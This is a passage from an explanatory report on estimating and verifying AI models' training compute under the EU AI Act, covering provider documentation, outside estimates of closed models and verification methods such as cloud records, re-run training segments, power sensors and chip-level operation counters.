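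Erben and colleagues likewise recommend notification when the provider commits its chips to the run, though they give different times for this in their study, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training. They also recommend a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. The Commission's guidelines don't require this sequence of reports.

An early estimate has to include planned fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. It should also allow for changes of plan, which can matter more than measurement errors. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped pre-training 7% short of its schedule, and other runs are extended. If the team behind the invented model decides halfway through to train on 15% more tokens, pre-training grows by 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two weeks would then start when the team makes that decision, because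 the provider then knows the model will cross the threshold, rather than weeks later when training reaches it.

Monitoring continues after release because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the model's lifecycle. If the invented model had stayed at 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each update added 3 × 10²³, the fourth update would take it over the threshold.

The notification has to give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method, including any approximations. The provider should compare its figure with the threshold before rounding, since 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP rounds to 1.0 × 10²⁵. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider.

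### What to write down

The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Act separately requires technical documentation that states the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues would add the chips used in each phase, the measured utilisation and the architecture, including the number of active parameters.

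A provider can put the main points on one page and attach the calculations. For the invented model, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version 1.0, estimate of 3 March, replaces the pre-training estimate of 12 October |
| Rules | Commission guidelines of 18 July 2025, cumulative training compute |
| Estimate | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Range | 8.5 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (19 in 20); up to 9.9 × 10²⁴ if all stage estimates are too low |
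| Stages | Compute, method and error for each of the four stages |
| Measured inputs | Steps, batch sizes, generated tokens, chip-hours |
| Calculated inputs | Operations per token, from a profiled step and a hand count; energy, from chip-hours at 0.91 kW |
| Assumed inputs | Length of discarded synthetic samples, for which no log exists |
| Second estimate | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, from 5.5 million H100-hours at 40%; 9% above the logs |
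| Left out | Evaluations, reward-model training, one abandoned branch of 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Uncertain rules | Scoring of rollouts, included at 8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Threshold decision | Below 10²⁵ FLOP; new estimate before any further training |
| Evidence | Location of logs, settings files, checkpoints and invoices; name of the person responsible |

Listing measured, calculated and assumed inputs in separate rows would have prevented the confusion over Apertus's 5 GWh. The abandoned branch doesn't count, but it helps explain the chip-hours. The provider should also keep earlier versions of the page, because they show what it knew when it decided whether to notify.

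## Estimating a closed model's compute from outside

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or its number of training tokens, and outside researchers have no logs, invoices or meter readings. They have to estimate the model's training compute from executives' remarks, satellite images of data centres, price lists and test scores. Each of these can supply one or two inputs to a formula, and researchers have to assume the rest.

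### What Epoch AI's grades mean

Many public estimates for closed models come from Epoch AI, which gives entries in its database one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The last two columns of the table apply these intervals to the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

| Grade | Interval | Typical basis | Whole interval above 10²⁵ FLOP if the estimate exceeds | Whole interval below 10²⁵ FLOP if the estimate is under |
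|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | Reported figures, or only the utilisation assumed | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further gaps, such as an unknown number format | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for hardware and training time | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²³ |

Even Epoch AI's best confidence grade allows a much wider margin of error than the Commission's 30%. Epoch AI bases the grade on the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are blank. For example, in a table that runs to June 2026, it grades Claude Fable 5 as Confident even though the model's compute field is blank.

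The grades are judgements, and some look too generous. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and grades the estimate Confident. Given the chip-hours OpenAI reported, that estimate requires 65% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic or 33% in 8-bit, and implies about 160 trillion training tokens. Beam's utilisation gives a more plausible figure of about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is outside the interval for a Confident grade.

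### Company statements

The best evidence is a figure from the developer. Inflection, for example, stated that its Inflection-2 model took 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. More often, a company gives its model's compute relative to another model's, and the researcher has to multiply that ratio by an estimate for the other model. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on its hardware and training time. That gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Inflection-2.5, and any percentage error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over to this result. But because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, Epoch AI assumed that it used at least as much compute, 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculated figure is below the EU threshold, while Epoch AI's figure is right at it.

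Estimating compute from a remark about cost takes extra steps. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. To convert that into FLOP, a researcher has to assume a price per chip-hour and a utilisation rate. Epoch AI's estimate for the model ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the upper end about nine times the lower.

A company's statements about compute can mislead when it doesn't say what it counted. "Ten times the compute" may refer to pre-training alone, and a company with a cluster of 100,000 chips may have used only some of them for the model. Version numbers are even weaker evidence of compute. Earlier GPT generations each took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models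 gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth as much.

### The Grok 4 estimate

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 mainly on company statements. It starts with Grok 3, whose training compute it estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and remarks by xAI and Elon Musk. It then makes an assumption about how much xAI scaled up training for Grok 4 and arrives at 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for a little over 100 days.

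The hours and the FLOP figure are consistent only if the chips reached 57% of their 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high, or 29% of their 8-bit peak. The 8-bit figure is plausible for pre-training, but xAI also reported a large increase in reinforcement learning, which uses chips inefficiently. If half the hours went to pre-training at 40% of the 16-bit peak and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than half the published estimate, though still twice California's threshold and 22 times the EU's.

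Epoch AI grades the estimate Speculative, which means a range from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and warns that xAI's statements are "often vague". It calculates the training cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the hardware's loss of value plus electricity, and gets $490 million both times. Both calculations start from the same 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't support the compute estimate. The energy figure of 310 GWh also starts from those hours, but an outsider could compare it with the site's power supply, since it works out to an average of about 130 MW over 100 days.

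### Data centres and training dates

If a researcher knows which cluster trained a model and when, the hardware formula gives an estimate without help from the company. Epoch AI used this method to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the cluster and the training duration than about the number of FLOP. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Training probably ran from May to September 2024, so Epoch AI estimated that it took 90 to 165 days.

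The geometric means of the two ranges are 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, that is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using both low values gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and using both high values gives 5.6 × 10²⁶. This range does not include uncertainty about utilisation.

This method can miss chips at other sites. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Gemini 2.5 Pro as another model trained across several clusters. Training dates are often uncertain too. A researcher who doesn't know them can use a rough limit of nine months, because Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer. In nine months, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

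Such limits become less informative as data centres grow. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. By November 2026 the largest was xAI's Colossus 2, which had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, three times the estimate for all of Grok 4's training.

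Outsiders can estimate a company's whole fleet fairly well, but it is harder to estimate how much of that capacity went into one model. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s based on disclosed electrical power, and 1.64 million based on reported cloud spending. Most of a company's chips are not training its next flagship model. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, while OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Assigning a year's research and training compute to one model could therefore overestimate that model's compute more than tenfold.

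### Price and speed

Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so larger models are usually slower and more expensive to serve. To estimate training compute from price, a researcher assumes that the ratio of two models' prices equals the ratio of their active parameter counts, and then assumes a number of training tokens.

Lockwood compares GPT-4.5's prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens with GPT-4o's $5 and $15. If GPT-4.5 had more active parameters by the same factor of 10 to 15, and trained on the same number of tokens, it took 10 to 15 times as much compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts GPT-4.5 at 10²⁶ to 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The data-centre estimate falls within that range, but the range is too wide to test it well.

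A high price can also reflect a large profit margin or a shortage of chips. Price comparisons are especially poor for models released far apart in time, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, according to Epoch AI. Price also doesn't indicate how long a model trained. For example, xAI charged the same per token for Grok 3 and Grok 4, even though Grok 4 had more reinforcement learning.

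The speed at which a model generates text can put an upper limit on its active parameters. Suppose a service runs a model on eight H100s and generates 100 tokens per second for one user. If each token needs its own pass, the chips read the active weights from memory 100 times a second. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second, so at one byte per weight the model has at most 270 billion active parameters. For 15 to 36 trillion training tokens, the standard formula then gives an upper limit of 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

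The user can measure the 100 tokens but not the number of chips. With 64 chips instead of eight, the limit would be eight times higher. If the software guesses ahead and gets three tokens out of each pass, the limit triples. The delay before an answer starts is an even worse guide to a model's size. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that this delay grows with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. With long prompts, differences in delay between these models may therefore reflect how they handle context more than how large they are.

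### Reading benchmark scores backwards

When nothing else is available, a researcher can estimate compute from how well the model performs. Epoch AI's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
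4. Take the median across all the benchmarks.

Small differences in score matter most near the top of the curve, where it flattens. If the score is s and the curve's steepness is k, a small error Δs changes the logarithm of compute by

Δs ÷ (k × s × (1 − s))

With k = 2 for each tenfold increase in compute, a one-percentage-point change in the score changes the compute estimate by about 5% when the model scores 50%, but by 27% when it scores 95%. A benchmark that most new models nearly solve is therefore almost useless for estimating their compute.

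Epoch AI tested its method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the seven results it lists wrongly put a model above the EU threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, it estimated 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a member trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴.

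The test used models from around 2024, and Epoch AI restricted the fit to those at least as compute-efficient as Llama 3. The method works best when the training recipe stays the same. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend, assuming it had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. But Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, apparently based on benchmark scores. The midpoint of the data-centre estimate is four times that figure.

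Reinforcement learning, better data and distillation all raise scores without a matching increase in compute, so an old curve usually overestimates the compute of newer models. For a distilled model such as DistilBERT, an estimate based on its score would be far higher than the compute used to train it. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models. Its later data show how large the error can be. The score in this table is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

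| Model | Release | Estimated compute | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Likely | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Likely | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Likely | 149.7 |

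DeepSeek-V3.2 scores half a point less than Grok 4 with an estimated 1/120 of the compute. Anyone who used Grok 4 as the reference for that score would overestimate DeepSeek-V3.2's compute by a factor of about 120. Part of the gap may be due to error in the Grok 4 estimate, but even the lower end of its interval is almost four times the DeepSeek-V3.2 estimate.

The trend over time supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. After two years, the difference is 16 points. If 6 points used to accompany a fivefold increase in compute, converting those 16 points with an old curve would give an increase of 5^(16/6), or about 70 times. The calculation is crude, but the factor of 2.2 from the 2024 test clearly doesn't apply to models from 2026.

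### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the claim in its title is very likely true. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten, depending on the benchmark. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one that uses the new techniques with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

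This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI attributes that to a lack of time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more data, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding, so OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

The explanation of OpenAI's options and motives is convincing, but it doesn't measure GPT-5's compute. The estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is Speculative, so its interval runs from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ and includes the entire data-centre range for GPT-4.5. By that estimate, GPT-5 used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-4.5 if GPT-4.5 used the data-centre midpoint of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but about the same amount if the older figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ is right. The data-centre evidence is better, so Epoch AI is probably right that GPT-5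 used less compute, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The claim also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also suggests that a larger model may have written training data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 did this for GPT-5, the EU's cumulative total would include the compute used to generate that text, and outsiders could not estimate how many tokens were generated.

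### Closed models released in 2026

As of mid-November 2026, neither the developers nor Epoch AI appear to have published a training-compute figure for any closed frontier model released that year. Epoch AI's table, which runs to June 2026, has no compute figures for that year's closed models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, Epoch AI still described Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from September to November include capability scores for GPT-6 Astra and new counts of chip shipments, but no training compute for a 2026 model.

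A researcher could estimate GPT-6 Astra's training compute by extending the industry trend. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so extrapolating from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives roughly 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. But this estimate uses no information about Astra beyond its release date, and a flagship model can fall well below the trend, as GPT-5 did.

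Judging whether a model's training compute is above a threshold is easier than estimating the amount. Epoch AI has no compute estimates for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but lists them as above 10²⁵ FLOP, because they probably build on base models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro and their developers had enough chips. The list, from 2025, contains 33 models that Epoch AI believes reached the threshold. It thinks another 22 probably didn't but can't rule it out.

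## Verifying a provider's declared figure

An outside estimate of a closed model's training compute can be off by a factor of ten or more. A regulator can order the provider to hand over better inputs, but then has to decide whether to believe them. Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-compliance, reporting too little compute for a model and not reporting the model at all. The checks a regulator could use against under-reporting range from reading the provider's documents to installing hardware that counts the operations. In general, checks that need more access can prove more but are further from being ready.

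### What the Commission can ask for

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists training compute among the documentation's required contents, so the AI Office can ask for the figure even if the provider believes its model is well below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model reaches the threshold, Article 52 requires the provider to include evidence of this in its notification. Article 91 lets the Commission request further information. Erben and colleagues think these powers are enough to obtain the inputs, such as chip-hours, utilisation, parameters and tokens, for several different estimates.

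The AI Act's maximum fine also applies to providers that ignore a request or give an inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts that maximum at the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The fine gives providers a good reason to answer truthfully, but it doesn't help the Commission detect false answers.

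If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. With access to the weights, its experts could count the parameters and profile a forward pass to confirm the operations per token. The weights don't record the number of training tokens, so the Commission would still have to rely on the provider for that figure. Mondaq mentions inspections of a company's premises only for certain AI systems, not for the models they are built on.

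The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Some of its requests concerned the safety and security of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As of early December 2026, no request or decision about a compute figure appears to have been made public, though the subject may have come up in private. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, and training compute is the simplest of those. The Commission also says the AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since August 2025.

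*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute. One of the three, Pour Demain, also published a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

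### Comparing independent estimates

Erben and colleagues' first proposal for checking a declared figure is to compare a hardware estimate with an operation count. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, or contradict other information from the provider, they would treat this as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also calculate its own estimate from the energy used in training. These checks are possible today because they need only documents and arithmetic.

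A factor of ten is a loose limit. Two estimates that both meet the Commission's 30% margin differ by less than a factor of two, so the AI Office could ask for an explanation whenever the gap is a factor of two or more. Many of these gaps will have innocent causes, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation.

Even a gap of more than tenfold can come from an honest mistake. For example, a provider that counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate its training compute by more than that. A regulator worried about under-reporting should pay more attention to a small gap that crosses the threshold, such as a declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a hardware estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

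The larger weakness is that the comparison can't detect fraud, as Erben and colleagues concede. All the inputs come from the provider, so agreement between them shows only that they are consistent. Comparing providers with each other helps a little. If one company reports a third of the utilisation that others reach with similar models and chips, the AI Office can ask why, though there may be a good explanation, as there was for Beam.

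Records from a third party, such as a utility's meter reading, are more useful for verification than the provider's own. The AI Office would need the reading itself, because the provider may have calculated the energy figure in its technical documentation from chip-hours, as the developers of Apertus did.

Employees can also provide evidence outside the company's official paperwork. The AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool, and Erben and colleagues note that the EU's directive on protecting whistleblowers applies to breaches of the AI Act. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If an employee could provide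 the original training log, the regulator could compare it with the version it received.

### Records held by cloud companies

When a provider rents chips from a cloud company, the company has records of which chips the provider had, for how long and how they were connected. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these records, an idea they take from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) by Heim and colleagues. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks suggest a large training run. Measurements of activity, such as the data traffic between machines, can help identify the type of workload more precisely.

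The records are most useful for clearing a customer whose rented chips couldn't have reached the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold even at peak speed. They are less conclusive when the customer rented more hours. Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the cloud company confirms 8 million H100-hours. If all the hours went into the model, the declared figure implies 28% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible. At 40% utilisation, the same hours would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. To verify the declared figure, an investigator would still need to establish the utilisation and how many of the hours went into the model.

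Confirming the hours is still useful, because it replaces one of the provider's claims with a figure from a cloud company that has its own reasons to bill correctly. That advantage shrinks if the two companies are closely connected and disappears if they are the same, as with Google, which sells cloud computing and develops Gemini. A provider with its own data centres has no cloud records. If a provider rents from several companies, each company's records cover only part of the training.

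Collecting the data is technically easy, since cloud companies already record most of it for billing. Requiring them to report it is legally harder, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe and a reporting duty would need either cooperation from other governments or enforcement abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which the provider asks its cloud company for the data and submits it as proof. This seems the most practical improvement for now, since a signed statement of chip types and hours would take little effort to produce and reveal nothing about the model's design.

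To find undeclared models, regulators would first have to know who has enough chips to train them. A 2023 US executive order partly addressed this by requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, and other companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its reporting limit would be too high for the EU anyway. The limit corresponds to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak, and a cluster of that speed running at 40% utilisation would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days. A cluster a tenth as large could reach it in a month without having to be reported.

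### Re-running parts of the training

A training log is only a claim until someone repeats part of the work. Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a technical report on monitoring hardware for AI chips, describe a version of it:

1. During training, the system saves snapshots of the chips' memory at random times.
2. For each snapshot, it stores a hash in secure hardware. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.
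3. In an audit, the developer hands over snapshots that match the stored hashes, together with the code and data that should lead from one to the next.
4. The auditor checks that they do, for instance by running that part of the training again.

If the log gives too few steps or too few tokens for a segment, the repeated training will normally not arrive at the next snapshot. The auditor can choose the segments at random and only has to repeat a small share of them. Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP divided into 1,000 equal segments. If a tenth of the segments in the log were false, 30 random checks would find at least one of them with a probability of

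1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Each segment takes 10²² FLOP, or about 7,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The 30 checks take about 210,000 chip-hours and would cost around $580,000 at the October 2026 transaction price. If only one segment in a hundred were false, the auditor would have to repeat more than a quarter of the run to be equally sure of finding one. Errors that rare hardly matter for a compute figure, because they would usually change the total by about 1%.

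Rounding complicates the method. Chips don't always add long lists of numbers in the same order, and each addition rounds its result, so repeating a step can give slightly different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between hashes proves nothing in this situation. One solution it mentions is to check whether the new result is within the range that such variation would produce. Developers can also force their chips to give identical results, but *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, warns that this can raise the cost or change the way the training normally runs. Although rounding doesn't affect the number of operations, the auditor has to allow some deviation because of it, and a generous allowance makes a false segment harder to recognise.

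A complete chain of snapshots, starting from random weights, would be strong evidence of how the provider trained the model, but much weaker evidence of where the training data came from. An auditor repeating the training would use only the finished file of any synthetic text, so the provider would have to log the generation of that text separately and let the auditor test that as well.

Some methods check the data without repeating the training. Models tend to fit recent training examples especially well, so a tester can look for signs that a checkpoint was recently trained on the data listed in the log. The proof-of-training-data protocol by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) uses this effect. *OVIG* points out that such tests don't by themselves show that the developer followed the declared training process, and a compute figure depends on whether it did.

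Working systems exist for smaller tasks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents one for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a closed model. The system divides the model into blocks of layers and records hashes of the values that pass between them. The customer can then select a block and a range of steps, and a protected part of a processor reruns only those steps for that block. Doing this for the pre-training of a frontier model would be a much larger project and would need a data centre that both the provider and the regulator trust, since each checkpoint is a full copy of the model.

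### Power and network sensors

Repeating segments can confirm the work a provider has declared, but not what its chips did the rest of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method for addressing this problem, called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a log of everything its chips did, and a verifier confirms as many entries as possible. The chip-hours that remain unconfirmed limit the size of any undeclared run.

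For example, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the verifier can confirm 95% of them, 1.08 million remain unexplained. Even at peak 8-bit speed, the chips could perform only 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, which is below the EU threshold. If the verifier could confirm only 93%, the maximum would rise to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an undeclared run above the threshold could no longer be ruled out. The share of hours that can go unexplained shrinks as data centres grow, and in a cluster ten times as large, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of them.

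Baker and colleagues propose combining this accounting with sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. A separate cluster that both sides trust would re-run parts of the declared work, and the sensors would show whether the declared jobs together account for what the data centre used.

Recomputation makes it harder to reconcile a declared figure with the work the chips executed. In the earlier example, where the provider declared 10²⁵ FLOP and the chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵, a verifier with sensor readings would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of unexplained work, enough to train a sizeable second model. One full repeat of the forward pass would explain only two thirds of it. The provider would have to account for the rest, perhaps with steps repeated after crashes or an abandoned branch.

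The simplest remedy is for the provider to declare the compute that counts, the operations the chips executed, and the recomputation settings for each period. The verifier can then re-run a segment with the same settings and measure its running time and power draw. Baker and colleagues discuss duplicated operations as a problem for compute accounting. They also note that nobody can yet predict well enough what utilisation a given job should reach on a given cluster, or how much power it should use. Without such a prediction, a verifier can't easily distinguish an inefficient run from an efficient one that shared its chips with other work.

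Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal undeclared training. He clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (text generation, reading prompts and idling) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed in with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

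These results are impressive for a probe that needs no access to the software, but they come from a single chip running a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The monitor also relies on recordings of the permitted work. If those are incomplete or unreliable, it can raise constant alarms or, worse, miss training without any warning. In earlier studies, classifiers trained on labelled examples reached accuracies of 97% and 98%, but detection fell sharply for some kinds of disguised training they had not seen before.

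Kimpson's probe could show when a chip was training. This would help because the cloud company's records don't show how many of a customer's hours went into training. Multiplying those hours by the chip's peak speed would give an upper limit on the training compute. The probe doesn't measure compute itself, because the analysis uses the shape of the current signal and ignores its strength.

Network sensors would record the data that chips exchange. In large training runs the chips share their results at every step, so a complete record could in principle confirm the number of steps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture all traffic in and out of a cluster for later checks, but the design is still schematic. Baker and colleagues expect that determined operators could get around both types of sensor until research advances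 substantially. Their standard is demanding because they have in mind hostile governments rather than companies supervised by a regulator.

### Chips that sign their own count

The most direct check would use a chip that counts its own operations and signs the result. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small processor to each AI chip, possibly as part of its network card, inside a tamper-evident case. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The processor would get the operation count from the chip's performance counters, from the code the chip runs or, less precisely, from its power use.

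Adding up the operation counts of thousands of chips is the difficult part, because the chips constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its own operations twice.

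FlexHEG avoids this by keeping a separate entry for every chip. The count starts at zero after a restart, and each message carries the sender's full list. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher value for the rest. In the example, A's list contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange. The finished model leaves the cluster with a signed certificate of the count.

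Data from outside may have taken a lot of compute to produce on another computer, so the system would record a hash of it, and an auditor could later confirm where the data came from. The system could accept small amounts of unexplained data, but it would keep a running total.

The signed total would include every operation that could have influenced the model, including some the Commission excludes, such as recomputation. If the provider had trained a teacher model on the same kind of hardware, the total would probably include that training too, because it influenced the outputs the student learned from. The Commission excludes it. Petrie and Aarne also note that the total may miss failed attempts at generating synthetic data, which the Commission does count, if the chips never send them on. Such a certificate would fit Casper and colleagues' broad definition better than the EU's. To fit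 the EU's definition, the hardware would have to report each stage separately, and the provider would have to prove which operations belonged to which stage.

None of this is ready to use, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their time estimates for the four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them. If chip makers built the processor into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older ones in frontier AI. Modified network cards for existing chips would be faster to deploy.

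Developers may accept the running costs. Petrie and Aarne guess that they would tolerate a 5% cost increase if regulation required it. One of the larger burdens, encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

A weaker form of signed evidence already exists. The H100 has secret keys fused into it during manufacture, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing uses them to confirm that a machine is running the software its operator claims. With detailed logs, an auditor could check which code and data a provider loaded for training. These logs can't show that the provider ran nothing else, and Nvidia doesn't claim that Confidential Computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between this technology and one that could resist a government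 with physical access to the chips. Petrie and Aarne think the weaker version may be enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat the checks is harder to hide. The AI Act is closer to that case than to an arms treaty, although many of the relevant data centres are outside the EU.

### How much the provider has to reveal

A leak during verification could cost a provider its model weights, which would be worth far more to a competitor than a compute figure. The checks differ greatly in what they expose:

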